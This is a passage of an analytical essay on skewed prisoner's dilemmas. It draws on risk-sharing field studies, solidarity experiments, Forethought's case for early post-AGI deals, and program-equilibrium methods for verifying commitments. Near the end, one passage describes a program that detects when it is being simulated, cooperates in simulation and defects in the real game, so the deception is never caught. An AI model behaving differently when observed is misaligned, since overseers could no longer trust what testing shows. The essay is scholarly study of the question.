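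Ligon and colleagues used six years of data on 106 of these households to compare four explanations. Households might consume only their own income, insure each other fully, make gifts that don't depend on the past, or give help that affects later transfers. The last explanation fitted the data best in all three villages. Full insurance fitted much worse, and even that fit required the implausible assumption that people in Aurepalle were extraordinarily cautious and people in Kanzara were almost indifferent to risk.

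The researchers then measured how much of a change in a household's share of village income carried over to its share of consumption. The figure was about 12% in Shirapur and 13% in Kanzara, and one version of their model predicted almost exactly that. In Aurepalle, the figure was 28%, but the same version predicted only 12.5%. It also predicted much more inequality than the villages had. Another version predicted inequality better but implied that consumption would hardly respond to income.

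Recorded income was higher than recorded consumption in every village and every year of the study, and in Aurepalle it was sometimes nearly three times as high. Either the records were wrong or the households were saving a great deal. Ligon and colleagues scaled incomes down to remove the difference, which amounts to assuming that villagers don't save. If many households did save, some of the protection attributed to neighbours in the model may have come from savings.

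Findings from other studies differ on why people help. According to Ligon and colleagues, Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig found that altruism made informal help easier to sustain in India and Pakistan. Susan Lund and Marcel Fafchamps found that rice farmers in the Philippines shared risks within networks of friends and family, but they found little evidence of altruism.

### Partners who keep no accounts

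Maasai herders in East Africa transfer livestock in two ways. In a relationship called *osotua* (literally "umbilical cord"), a herder asks for animals only when in need, and the partner gives them if that won't endanger the partner's own survival. Neither partner keeps accounts. In an *esile* (debt) relationship, people keep track of what they have given and expect repayment.

Osotua is close to the yielding rule because the answer to a request depends on how much each partner has at stake, not on who gave last. Unlike the yielding rule, it excuses herders from giving when their own survival is in danger, much as players in the coin-toss example might excuse each other from yielding in the big rounds. Esile is closer to the informal loans in Ligon and colleagues' model.

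Researchers have compared giving according to need with keeping accounts in computer simulations, in which herders drop out if their herds stay below a minimum size for too long. The Human Generosity Project's *What are “Need-Based Transfers”?* reports that both kinds of transfer pooled risk better than no transfers, but giving according to need pooled it better than keeping accounts, and more herders survived. A debtor who has just lost most of a herd will struggle to repay, so a partner who keeps accounts may refuse help when the debtor most needs it.

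The simulated herders, however, followed whichever rule the researchers gave them. The simulation shows that two herders are better off if both practise osotua, just as two players are better off with the yielding rule. It doesn't explain why a herder with plenty of cattle wouldn't take help from a partner and later refuse to give any. Part of the explanation may be that a partner who survives can help in the future, so the herder has a reason to keep that partner herding even if the partner owes nothing.

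According to the Human Generosity Project, both customs survive because some needs are easier to predict than others. When people can see a need coming, they can agree in advance to exchange favours. A drought or disease gives them no time to arrange an exchange, and the partner who needs help may have nothing to offer in return. Skewed dilemmas are more like these unpredictable needs if neither player can tell when a dilemma will come up or whom it will favour.

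The economist Fafchamps adds that societies rely most on mutual help when life is most precarious. People in richer countries return to it during wars and natural disasters. He quotes the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who wrote that "it is scarcity not sufficiency that makes people generous." This fits the repeated-game account, since people who are likely to need rescuing have more to lose by refusing to rescue others. But hardship may also make people more sympathetic, and an observer who sees only the help can't easily tell the two motives apart.

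### Giving to people one will never meet again

An experiment can separate these motives by ruling out future interaction. If people yield only to protect a relationship, they should then stop yielding. The "built-in solution" that a commenter described in 2010 was supposed to work even between strangers, as in the example of ten cents against a life.

In *An Experimental Solidarity Game* (1995, final version 1998), Selten and Ockenfels put 120 people into groups of three. Each person had a two-thirds chance of winning 10 German marks and otherwise got nothing. Before the draws, everyone decided how much of their winnings they would give, if they won, to one loser or to each of two losers. No one could connect a gift to the person who made it.

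A selfish person would promise nothing, even before the draws, because their own gift had no effect on what the others gave. Yet the great majority of participants promised substantial gifts. They did so even though a gift of one mark gave the loser only one mark, whereas yielding in the coin-toss example turns a loss of 1 into a gain of 80.

Sympathy for the losers doesn't fully explain what participants did. The most common pattern, seen in 36% of participants, was to give the same total whether there were one or two losers. Someone who promised 4 marks to a single loser would promise 2 marks each to two. A person who cared mainly about how the losers ended up would normally give more when twice as many people needed help. These participants behaved more as if they had set aside a fixed sum for being decent.

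Participants who gave more also expected others to give more. This would happen if people treated their own choice as evidence of what others would do, as superrational players are supposed to. It would also happen if generous people assumed that others were like them, or if people wanted to give their fair share and based it on what they thought was normal. Selten and Ockenfels compare their finding to the "false consensus effect", the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's attitudes.

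Everyone in the experiment fixed their gifts before the draws and couldn't take them back after winning. The experiment therefore tests whether people will commit to helping a stranger when they might turn out to be either the helper or the one in need. It provides less evidence about whether people would yield once they knew their roles.

The results also depend on who is playing. Women gave more than men on average, and men who studied economics were more selfish than other men, though Selten and Ockenfels found no such difference among women. In *Types and patterns*, Ockenfels and Weimann (1999) ran this game and another cooperation game in eastern and western Germany. The easterners behaved significantly more selfishly, although the two groups shared a language and, until 1945, a history. This suggests that people learn generosity towards strangers at least partly from the society around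 them.

In 2007, separate teams led by T. K. Ahn and Martin Beckenkamp compared prisoner's dilemmas with equal and unequal payoffs, and both reported less cooperation when the payoffs were unequal. This is at most weak evidence against the built-in solution. If everyone followed the yielding rule, all the low-stakes players would cooperate and all the high-stakes players would defect, so the overall cooperation rate would be only 50%. A fair test would use a large difference in stakes, measure cooperation separately for each role, and ask low-stakes players whether they expected the other side to cooperate.

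### When the relationship continues

Gary Charness and Garance Genicot studied repeated risk sharing in an experiment published in 2009. Pairs of university students received uneven incomes that depended on luck, and in each round the luckier student could transfer money to the other. Transfers doubled when the experimenters increased the chance that a pair would stay together. That chance shouldn't have mattered if sympathy were the students' only motive, so at least part of their generosity was an investment in the relationship.

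Participants can also bring existing relationships into an experiment. *Risk Pooling, Commitment and Information* (2003) describes a field experiment in which villagers could form groups to pool their risks. In four of the five villages where the researchers could check, the networks people formed in the game were significantly correlated with their real-life networks. A villager who let a partner down in the game would still live near that partner afterwards, so the players may treat what looks to an experimenter like a single encounter as part of a continuing relationship.

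Even strangers who know they are anonymous may act partly out of habit. Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, proposes that people who decide intuitively treat a one-off game like its everyday counterpart, which may be repeated, while people who stop to think respond to the one-off game itself. A person with ten cents at stake might then yield to a stranger by instinct, because yielding usually benefits people who will meet again, but become less willing after working out that this stranger can never return the favour.

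This would mean that the built-in solution is real, but is a habit suited to lasting relationships that people also apply to single encounters. Capraro says that his hypothesis accounts for most of the experimental results, though not all. Some of the experiments' methods also have weaknesses. For example, experimenters often give participants only five or ten seconds to choose, to make them rely on intuition, but participants may already have thought the problem through while reading the instructions.

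Researchers could use newer tools to test these explanations against each other. Claessens offers an open-source online version of the Survival Game, in which two players face risks like those herders face. Researchers can use it to test whether people start keeping accounts when risks become more predictable, and whether giving according to need depends on empathy.

The commenter was therefore right that many people will give something up for a stranger without expecting a reward, and the choice is as easy as possible when ten cents is weighed against a life. But the experiments involved small sums, and the amount people gave varied with their background and their chances of meeting again. They don't show that someone would yield to a stranger when yielding meant losing a lot, even if the stranger had far more to lose. A paperclip maximizer has no sympathy for its opponent and may never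 have learned the habits of people who live among neighbours. If it also rejects the arguments for updateless choice and for keeping promises, then of these reasons, only the prospect of another round could make it yield.

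## Whether future dilemmas will favour both sides, and when to commit

All the reasons for yielding, except sympathy and habit, depend on a real chance of holding, or having held, the other role. In the coin-toss example, a fair coin provides that chance. The lives and cents games had no coin, and each pair of players knew only about the one lopsided game they were playing.

### One lopsided game as evidence

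A critic in the 2010 discussion argued that one lopsided dilemma is no evidence that others are equally lopsided in the other direction. The critic wrote that some entity could in theory torture an innocent person whenever the critic eats a banana, but nothing suggests this happens, so the critic will keep eating bananas. Likewise, a player shouldn't accept the worst outcome of a real dilemma because others might exist in theory.

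The commenter who had proposed committing to yield asked the critic for evidence that future dilemmas would be unbalanced in the critic's favour. Players don't know which dilemmas they will meet, so they should prepare for all of them.

The banana comparison is weaker than it looks, because someone with no evidence can just as easily imagine an entity that tortures people whenever the critic *refuses* a banana. The two threats cancel out, so neither gives the critic a reason to change what they eat. A contributor to *Who's afraid of acausal trades* makes the same point about distant beings who might reward us for placing an apple in a certain spot. About half of them might strongly want *no* apples there, and we can't tell which kind is more common.

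The two roles in a skewed dilemma have different amounts at stake, so the possible gains and losses don't cancel out for a player who doesn't know which role they will have. Compared with mutual cooperation, a player who follows the yielding rule loses 3 in one role and gains 40 in the other. If the roles are equally likely, the player gains on average.

The critic's argument is stronger against guesses about the other player. For every partner one can imagine who would yield in return, one can imagine another who wouldn't, and even odds that the partner would yield may not be good enough. The commenter conceded that players can't use this kind of coordination unless they can verify each other's commitments or ways of reasoning.

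Ignorance about the roles doesn't by itself justify equal odds. Under the principle of indifference, possibilities are equally likely when nothing favours any of them, but the odds depend on how one lists them. If a paperclip maximizer lists "I have more at stake" and "the human has more at stake", its probability of having more at stake is one half. If it instead lists disputes over medicine, food and metal, and only metal matters more to it than to the human, the probability is one third. The principle doesn't determine which list is right, so the commenter's question doesn't establish that the odds are even, but the commenter's argument doesn't require even odds.

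### How even the odds must be

Suppose a player in the coin-toss example has a probability p of getting the high stakes. The yielding rule gives that player 100p on average. Mutual cooperation gives 60p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 57p. The yielding rule is better when

100p > 3 + 57p, that is, when p > 3/43, or about 0.07.

The other player needs the same minimum chance, so both prefer the yielding rule when p is between about 0.07 and 0.93. If the alternative is mutual defection, which gives 1 + 19p, the minimum falls to 1/81, and both prefer the rule when p is between about 0.012 and 0.988.

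The narrower range applies to players who can make binding agreements, since they could agree to cooperate instead, and the wider range applies to players who would otherwise both defect.

In general, if a player gains g from the rule in the high-stakes role and loses l in the low-stakes role, p must be greater than l/(g + l). As the stakes become more equal, g shrinks and the odds must be more even. The table shows this for a game where the low-stakes player's payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0 and the high-stakes player's are k times as large.

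| Ratio of stakes, k | Both prefer yielding to mutual cooperation | Both prefer yielding to mutual defection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | At no odds | 0.14 to 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.08 to 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.23 to 0.77 | 0.03 to 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.03 to 0.97 | 0.003 to 0.997 |

The critic's objection is serious at a ratio of 4, because a player needs good evidence that the odds are nearly even before committing. But if the ratio is 100, a player would need good evidence of a large imbalance to justify refusing to commit.

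One game is weak evidence of such an imbalance. Suppose a player starts out thinking that every long-run frequency of getting the high stakes, from never to always, is equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, after n games in a row with the low stakes, the player should estimate its chance of getting the high stakes next time at 1/(n + 2). After one game, this is one third. In the coin-toss example, the player should still prefer the yielding rule to mutual cooperation after twelve such games, when its chance is 1/14, but not after thirteen. (An updateless agent wouldn't lower its estimate because of the game it is in, but it still needs a starting estimate from somewhere.)

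Some players can't honestly name a probability. In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) adapt the Pareto principle for groups whose members have imprecise beliefs, applying it to preferences that hold despite the imprecision. If both players could say only that p was between 0.2 and 0.8, the yielding rule would beat mutual cooperation for both of them at every value in that range. If they couldn't rule out any value from 0 to 1, the rule would no longer be better for both players at every value they considered possible.

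In other cases, the players know the odds are badly uneven. A village at the tail of an irrigation canal nearly always has more to lose in a dispute over water than a village at the head. Suppose their disputes have the payoffs of the coin-toss example and the tail village has the high stakes 97% of the time. The head village expects 3 from the yielding rule and 4.71 from mutual cooperation, so it refuses to commit to the rule.

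Uneven odds make a fully reciprocal promise unattractive to one side, but the villages can still do better than mutual cooperation with a more limited one. The tail village could promise to yield whenever it has the low stakes, while the head village promises to yield in only a fifth of its low-stakes disputes, chosen by lottery. Both would cooperate in the rest. The head village would then expect 5.33 instead of 4.71, and the tail village 66.0 instead of 58.3. In the coin-toss example, some bargain like this exists whenever each player has any chance of getting the high stakes.

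### When the players disagree about the odds

Armstrong's theorem, which says that players should use one fixed weight μ in every game, assumes that they agree on how likely each game is. If they don't, the efficient weight changes from game to game, as Critch showed in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). Critch studied two parties with different beliefs sharing a machine that acts for both, but the result also applies to two players choosing a joint rule.

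Suppose player 1 thinks game j has probability pⱼ and player 2 thinks it has probability qⱼ. Each judges a rule by their own expected payoff, so an efficient rule maximizes the sum of pⱼaⱼ + μqⱼbⱼ over all the games, where aⱼ and bⱼ are the payoffs in game j. The players maximize the sum by maximizing each term separately. Dividing by pⱼ shows that in game j they should choose the outcome with the highest

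U₁ + μ(qⱼ/pⱼ)U₂.

If the players agree on how likely each game is, qⱼ/pⱼ is 1 and the weight is always μ. If player 2 thought a game was three times as likely as player 1 did, player 2's payoff in that game counts for three times as much as it would if they had agreed. Each player gives up influence in games they don't expect to play in return for influence in games they do.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will either split a cake between them or give it all to one of them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot that uses a fixed weight can't give both of them an expected 27. Depending on the weight, it gives every cake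 to Alice, splits every cake or gives every cake to Bob. At some weights two of these options tie, but no way of choosing between them gives both 27 either.

In a skewed dilemma, disagreement can make yielding inefficient by the players' own beliefs. Suppose both players in the coin-toss example are pessimists, and each is 96% sure that the other will get the high stakes. Each expects 4 from the yielding rule and 5.28 from mutual cooperation. If μ is 1, then in the game where player 1 has the high stakes, player 2's payoff has a weight of 0.96/0.04 = 24. Mutual cooperation scores 60 + 24 × 3 = 132, and yielding by player 2 scores 100. The same is true with the roles reversed, so the players should cooperate in both games, which no fixed weight would recommend.

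Critch assumes that the players know each other's beliefs and have already taken them into account. He calls this assumption critical, and it matters for the pessimists. If player 1 learns that player 2 is 96% sure of the opposite, player 1 should wonder what player 2 knows. Both might then move towards even odds and become willing to yield.

### Whether gains from mistaken beliefs count

Like the pessimists, two optimists who are each 90% sure of getting the high stakes can't both be right. Each expects 90 from the yielding rule, but together they will get only 100.

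Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argued that when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons, their agreement shouldn't bind anyone judging on society's behalf. He called this spurious unanimity and considered it especially common under uncertainty, where people can disagree about probabilities and values yet still prefer the same option. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces impossibility theorems about group choice to spurious unanimity.

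*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a test that a deal passes if everyone affected prefers it and would still prefer it under some single shared belief, whether or not anyone actually holds that belief. Suppose Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks there is a one-third chance, and they bet a dollar on it. Neither minds risk, so no shared belief could make both of them want to bet, and the bet fails the test.

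Their other example is a start-up that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. Agnes, the founder, gives it a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry gives it only a 30% chance but doesn't mind risk, so he puts up the million in return for half the profit. This deal passes because it doesn't depend on their disagreement: both would still want it if they agreed on either figure.

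The cake rule fails this test. Alice prefers it to an even split only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third. The yielding rule passes, since both players would prefer it to mutual cooperation at any shared estimate between 0.07 and 0.93. The optimists exaggerate their gains, but they would have good reason to sign even if they didn't.

No shared belief could lead both pessimists to prefer mutual cooperation to yielding, because their chances of getting the high stakes would have to add up to 1 and so couldn't both be below 0.07. If both players in the coin-toss example reject the yielding rule because each expects to do most of the yielding, at least one of them is mistaken.

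Mongin, and Gilboa and colleagues, ask what an outside observer should endorse. A self-interested player might be willing to profit from a partner's mistake, but it can't be sure that the mistake is its partner's, and it may have trouble collecting its winnings. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, suggest that contracts with built-in bets could make negotiations more successful, provided that the parties are still willing to honour them after the bets are settled. A player who lost such a bet has also learned that it probably misjudged the odds, which gives it another excuse to back out.

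### Insurance sold too late

If a commitment is worth making, players have to make it before they know their roles, as Armstrong insisted. He argued that an agent that has thought about Nesov's coin puzzle in advance should turn itself into the sort of agent that pays Omega, and that any reasonable agent will do so early. But in *Acausal trade*, Armstrong (2017) argues that an agent that first thinks about the puzzle when Omega announces that the coin came up tails would not profit by paying, since it has been lucky and has no reason to undo its luck.

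In Armstrong's variation, Omega replaces the coin with the statement that 17 × 19 = 323. The agent doesn't immediately know whether this is true, and could commit to paying before finding out. He thinks it should just do the multiplication. By the same reasoning, a player who could easily find out its role before signing the yielding rule might prefer to look first, as long as its partner didn't know.

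Armstrong argues that even an early commitment can't cover every case. Suppose Omega says there was a 50% chance that you would have been born as someone with completely different values. Armstrong calls an agreement to serve those values non-existence insurance. It is always too late to make one for selfish reasons, because you already had your own values by the time you could first agree to anything. The yielding rule doesn't require this insurance, because a human who signs with a paperclip maximizer will be human in either role and is unsure only about which game they will face.

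Players don't have to sign as early as possible, though. Suppose that in the coin-toss example a public forecast predicts who will get the high stakes and is right 90% of the time. The player predicted to get the low stakes still expects more from the yielding rule (10) than from mutual cooperation (8.7), and so signs. If the forecast is right 95% of the time, that player expects less from the yielding rule (5) than from mutual cooperation (5.85), and so refuses. The players can therefore learn a good deal about the odds and still agree to the fully reciprocal rule, as long as they both have the same information.

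### Forethought's case for early deals

In March 2026, Forethought, an organisation that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, published a longer argument for committing early, *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* The paper considers the time before and during an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI. It argues that some deals benefit everyone only while nobody knows how things will turn out. This is a reason not to postpone all lasting decisions until after the explosion, as many people favour doing because society will know more by then. Unlike the cake rule, these deals don't require the parties to disagree about the odds.

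In the main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each. Both value every tenfold increase in resources equally, so the gamble is worth only as much to each of them as a guaranteed 100 units, and the deal offers fifty times that amount.

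Forethought measures the surplus from a deal by subtracting from the 10,000 units the guaranteed amounts that the two powers would accept instead of the gamble. If p is the chance that the United States wins, the surplus is

10,000 − 10⁴ᵖ − 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾.

| Chance that the United States wins | Surplus from a deal | Share of all resources |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9,800 | 98.0% |
| 0.90 | 6,016 | 60.2% |
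| 0.95 | 3,688 | 36.9% |
| 0.99 | 879 | 8.8% |

Both powers prefer an even split to the gamble when p is between about 0.08 and 0.92. Outside that range, they can still both gain from an uneven split, as the two villages can. When p is 0.99, the United States would demand at least 91% of the resources and China would settle for about 0.01%.

Waiting tends to reduce the surplus. If the odds are even today but move to 90% in favour of one side by next year, the surplus will fall from 9,800 to 6,016, whichever side pulls ahead. Uneven odds could also become more even, but reasonable people can't expect their own estimate to move in a particular direction, and Forethought shows that the possible losses outweigh the possible gains. The stronger side may be tempted to hold out for better terms. The weaker side can offer it a larger share now without ending up worse off, because waiting would lose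 some of the surplus.

### Risk aversion and unequal stakes

The great-power deal resembles the yielding rule, but it depends on risk aversion. If the two powers valued each extra unit as much as the last, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units to each and they would have no reason to share. In the coin-toss example, the payoffs already include the players' attitudes to risk, and the gain comes from one game mattering more than the other.

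A deal to share resources is mathematically connected to a skewed dilemma, though its unequal stakes come from risk aversion, whereas a skewed dilemma has them from the start. If each tenfold increase in resources is worth 1, controlling 10,000 units is worth 4, 5,000 is worth about 3.7 and 1 is worth 0. A power that has won therefore gives up about 0.3 by sharing equally, while the loser gains 3.7. The winner is in effect the low-stakes player, and the deal is a promise that the winner will give way. The formula l/(g + l) then gives 0.3/4, or about 0.08, which is Forethought's lower limit for an even split.

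Another of the paper's examples is closer to the skewed dilemma because neither party minds risk. Ava and Ben each have 50 units. There is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is correct, in which case Ava thinks each unit can do a hundred times as much good. Ben values his units equally either way. He promises Ava all 50 of his units if the theory is correct, and she promises him 6 of hers if it isn't. The expected value of Ben's resources rises from 50 to 50.4, and Ava's rises from 545 to about 1,040. Like the players in the coin-toss example, each gives way where it matters less to them. Ava and Ben don't have to be equally likely to benefit, because the amounts they promise take the odds into account.

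### Deciding before one is wise enough

Forethought mainly worries that early deals might lead people to make enormous, irreversible decisions before they are wise enough. The paper distinguishes two kinds of regret. People who buy insurance and never need it may wish they had kept their money, but they knew this might happen and made no mistake. Other people regret a deal because they later realize they misjudged it. For example, in the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people had no experience of share markets and were struggling with very high inflation, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

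The paper suggests requiring people to show that they understand a deal, capping how much of their future resources they can stake (at 10%, for example), and cancelling deals that were clearly unwise given what people could have known when they made them. Courts already release people from some contracts because of mistake or duress. It is hard to tell a real mistake from disappointment at the result. A low-stakes player should be able to escape the yielding rule by showing that its chance of getting the high stakes was never more than 1%, but not just because it lost the toss.

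Players can also commit for a limited time. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. But by the time a deal is reviewed, one side may have become much stronger and able to demand new terms, which removes some of the benefit of agreeing early.

Forethought concludes that society should allow at least some early deals, with safeguards, and is most enthusiastic about power-sharing between states. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* argues the opposite, that humanity should end the present period of acute danger, and the time pressure it brings, before making lasting decisions. Waiting is good advice when the options will still be there later, but it doesn't help two players who will know their roles by then.

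Several readers proposed a middle course. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where finm (2026), in *[Linkpost] Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* summarized the paper, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested agreeing only on general principles and trusting wiser people in the future to apply them fairly. Players in skewed dilemmas could similarly agree now that whoever has less at stake will give way, and decide later how to measure the stakes. They would avoid locking in a bad measure, but they might end up arguing over the choice once each side knew which measure it preferred.

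Another forum commenter, OscarD, wanted the two powers to build a joint superintelligence that would work out what is morally right. Each side presumably believes that honest reflection would vindicate its own values, so both should expect to gain. OscarD counted this as an advantage over Forethought's deals, which don't exploit such disagreements. By Gilboa and colleagues' test, relying on such a disagreement is a reason for caution, because any gain that depends on both sides expecting vindication would disappear if they shared the same beliefs. Michael Dickens objected that if the two powers could cooperate on superintelligence, they should agree not to build it until there was a broad consensus on how to do so safely.

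A commenter on the same linkpost at LessWrong doubted that some kinds of agents need early deals. They could wait, think hard, and then have everyone whose house didn't burn down pay a little to those whose houses did. This is the updateless position, and it would remove the problem of when to commit. The commenter admitted that some agents may not be capable of it by the time it first matters. The commenter also thought that even someone confident that it will work without advance coordination should support early deals that, for example, reduce conflict between agents who don't share that view.

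## Whether the other side's commitment can be checked

A player who will probably hold the high stakes gains little from that if the other player won't yield. The commenter who proposed precommitting in 2010 therefore added the condition that the other player must have made a matching commitment. Without it, a self-interested player would have no reason to commit.

Suppose each player in the coin-toss example decides before the toss either to follow the yielding rule with any partner, as a binding commitment, or to stay free and always defect. The table shows what each player can expect.

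| | Partner commits | Partner stays free |
|---|---|---|
| Player commits | 50 | 10 |
| Player stays free | 50.5 | 10.5 |

A player who doesn't commit gets 0.5 more whatever the partner does, but if neither commits, each gets 10.5 instead of the 50 they would get if both did. A promise to yield to everyone therefore doesn't remove the problem, because deciding whether to make it is itself a prisoner's dilemma, though one with the same payoffs for both players.

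A conditional commitment, which applies only towards players who have made a matching one, changes this. Suppose a share q of possible partners yield only to committed players, and the rest never yield. A player who commits to yielding to everyone averages 20 + 80q with the high stakes and 0 with the low stakes, or 10 + 40q overall. A player who never commits gets 10.5, so committing to yield to everyone is better when q is above 1/80. A player who commits to yielding only to other committed players averages 10.5 + 39.5q, which is better than never committing whenever q is above zero.

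Players who yield to everyone can still tempt their partners not to commit. If a share u of players yield to everyone and a share q yield only to the committed, a player who stays uncommitted gets 10.5 + 40u, and one who commits conditionally gets 10.5 + 39.5(u + q). Committing conditionally does better when q > u/79, so one player who yields only to the committed for every 79 who yield to everyone is enough to remove the temptation.

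### How reliable the check must be

These figures assume that players can always tell who has committed. Suppose instead that a partner who checks wrongly rejects a committed player with probability r, and wrongly accepts an impostor, who would never yield in return, with probability a. A player who yields to everyone then expects 10 + 40q(1 − r), and an impostor expects 10.5 + 40qa. Commitment beats imitation when

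q(1 − r − a) > 1/80.

The left side is how much more often partners yield to a player because its commitment is real. The required difference is 1.25 percentage points, the same as an updateless player needed from the link between its choice and its partner's. If every partner checks, a test that accepts 60% of committed players and 58% of impostors is good enough.

An even prisoner's dilemma needs a much better test. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates with partners who check gets 3(1 − r), and an impostor gets 1 + 3a, so the gap between the two acceptance rates must be more than 33 percentage points. A poor test can work when the stakes are lopsided because the player who yields gives up far less than the other player gains.

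A player who checks its partners will also sometimes yield to an impostor. If all the uncommitted players are impostors, the player who checks does better than the impostors when a/(1 − r) is less than 79q/(1 + 79q).

| Share of players who are committed | Most impostors that can pass for every 100 committed players who pass, at equal numbers tested |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98 |
| 50% | 97 |
| 10% | 88 |
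| 1% | 44 |

If a test makes commitment only barely worthwhile, players may still miss most of the gains. If everyone is committed but the test detects only half of them, each player's expected payoff is 30.25, less than the 31.5 from reliable mutual cooperation.

Error rates also depend on how hard impostors try. When everyone else is committed, a perfect disguise brings 50.5 and a real commitment brings 50, so the disguise is worth only 0.5 to a player who could commit without giving up any payoff. It is worth 40 to a player who can't commit, which makes impostors of this kind more worrying.

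### Whether a prisoner's dilemma allows commitments

The critic in the 2010 discussion had a more basic objection, that a situation is only a prisoner's dilemma if the players can't commit credibly. If the prisoners could sign an enforceable contract to stay silent, they would have no dilemma.

The critic is right that an effective commitment changes the game. But the order of the payoffs defines the dilemma, and whether the players can commit beforehand is a separate question of fact about them. If they can, they are playing a larger game in which they first choose their commitments and then play the original dilemma.

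*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, an essay from August 2023, similarly argues that causal decision theorists can cooperate even in a single game if a conditional commitment is available.

The essay discusses a monetary example that closely resembles the yielding rule. Nate Soares, who defends a family of theories related to updateless choice, imagines a market that will offer Alice and Bob one of two trades with equal probability. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1. In the other, Bob gains $1,000,000 and Alice loses $1. Soares expects smart players to accept whichever trade appears, without any side deal. The essay replies that a causal decision theorist could commit to the same policy in advance, and that players who made no commitment need a separate reason to think their decisions are linked. Following the same decision theory isn't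 enough, since they may model the problem differently or disagree about which evidence about each other matters.

A commenter on *The true prisoner's dilemma with skewed payoff matrix* argued that two minds can't coordinate through logic alone and need access to each other's source code. The access has to be mutual. If a superior being can predict a human but the human can't predict it, the being has no reason to match its choice to the human's, because the human can't respond to what it does. The scenario stipulates only that each player knows "some specifics" about how the other decides. Another participant in the discussion thought this was too little to act on and wanted to know exactly what each side had been told.

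### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) assumes full access to source code. Each player submits a computer program to play on their behalf, and each program can read the other's code. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each player can therefore submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text matches its own and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate. A player who submits a different program faces defection and gets at most the payoff for mutual defection. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium even though the players meet only once.

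The players in the coin-toss example could each submit a similar program before the toss. If the other program is identical, it cooperates with the low stakes and defects with the high stakes. Otherwise it always defects. If both players submit this program, each has an expected payoff of 50. A player who submits something else against it gets at most 20 with the high stakes and 1 with the low stakes, an average of 10.5, so staying free no longer brings the extra 0.5 that made it attractive.

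Whether programs can support the full rule depends on when the players choose them. Tennenholtz proves that programs can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure if the others tried to punish them. Before the toss, each player can secure 10.5. After it, the low-stakes player can secure 1 but gets 0 by yielding, so no pair of programs chosen then can support the full rule.

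Programs submitted late could still achieve part of it. Suppose the low-stakes program always cooperates with its counterpart, and the high-stakes program cooperates only a third of the time. The low-stakes player gets 1, the same as it could secure by defecting, and the high-stakes player gets about 86.7. Averaged over the two roles, each player gets 43.8. But the low-stakes player has no reason to prefer this to mutual cooperation, which programs can support just as well.

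Exact matching is also fragile. Two players may be equally willing to yield, but if one has added a blank line to its program, both will defect. A player can avoid this by having its program run the other one instead of comparing texts. Oesterheld's program for the ordinary dilemma cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise does whatever the other program does against it. Without ε, two such programs would simulate each other forever.

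To follow the yielding rule, the program would have to simulate the game with the roles reversed. When it has the low stakes, it would yield with probability ε. Otherwise it would simulate the other program with the low stakes and copy its choice. Two such programs always yield, even if their code is written differently, after an average of 1/ε nested simulations. An opponent that never yields gets only 10.5 + 40ε, or 10.9 if ε is 1%.

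An opponent that can tell when it is being simulated could deceive such a program by yielding in the simulation and defecting in the real game. In a single skewed dilemma, the high-stakes player's willingness to yield appears only in simulation, so nobody would ever detect the deception.

### Lawyers and shared lotteries

Conditional promises can also contradict each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes two shops that each advertise a price of $500 but promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Similarly, if one player in a prisoner's dilemma promises to match the other's action and the other promises to do the opposite of what the first does, they can't both keep their promises.

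Their solution is to make each commitment depend on the other player's commitment, never on the resulting action. In one example, a divorcing couple can hire flexible or tough lawyers, who recognize each other's type. A flexible lawyer cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, and a tough one is always aggressive. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, neither gains by changing. The arrangement is voluntary because either spouse may decline to hire a lawyer.

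Kalai and colleagues prove that a rich enough set of such devices can support every outcome that gives both players at least what they could secure alone, including outcomes that require a lottery. They also show how the players can hold the lottery without a referee. Each player picks a random number between 0 and 1, then they add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. The result is fair as long as at least one player picks fairly.

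The two villages on the irrigation canal need something like this because the head village has an obvious motive to rig the lottery that makes it yield in a fifth of its low-stakes disputes. With the shared lottery, it could yield whenever the result was below 0.2.

The theorem supports so many agreements that the players may not settle on the same one. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office with an unlimited stack of contracts. A sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one, which they are unlikely to do unless they talk first.

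### One number instead of a whole program

Players may be able to check each other with less information. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each player submits a policy, and each policy receives only a single number measuring how differently the policies make the decision at hand. A mediator might supply the number, or the players might know that their policies came from the same code base. The number can include random error.

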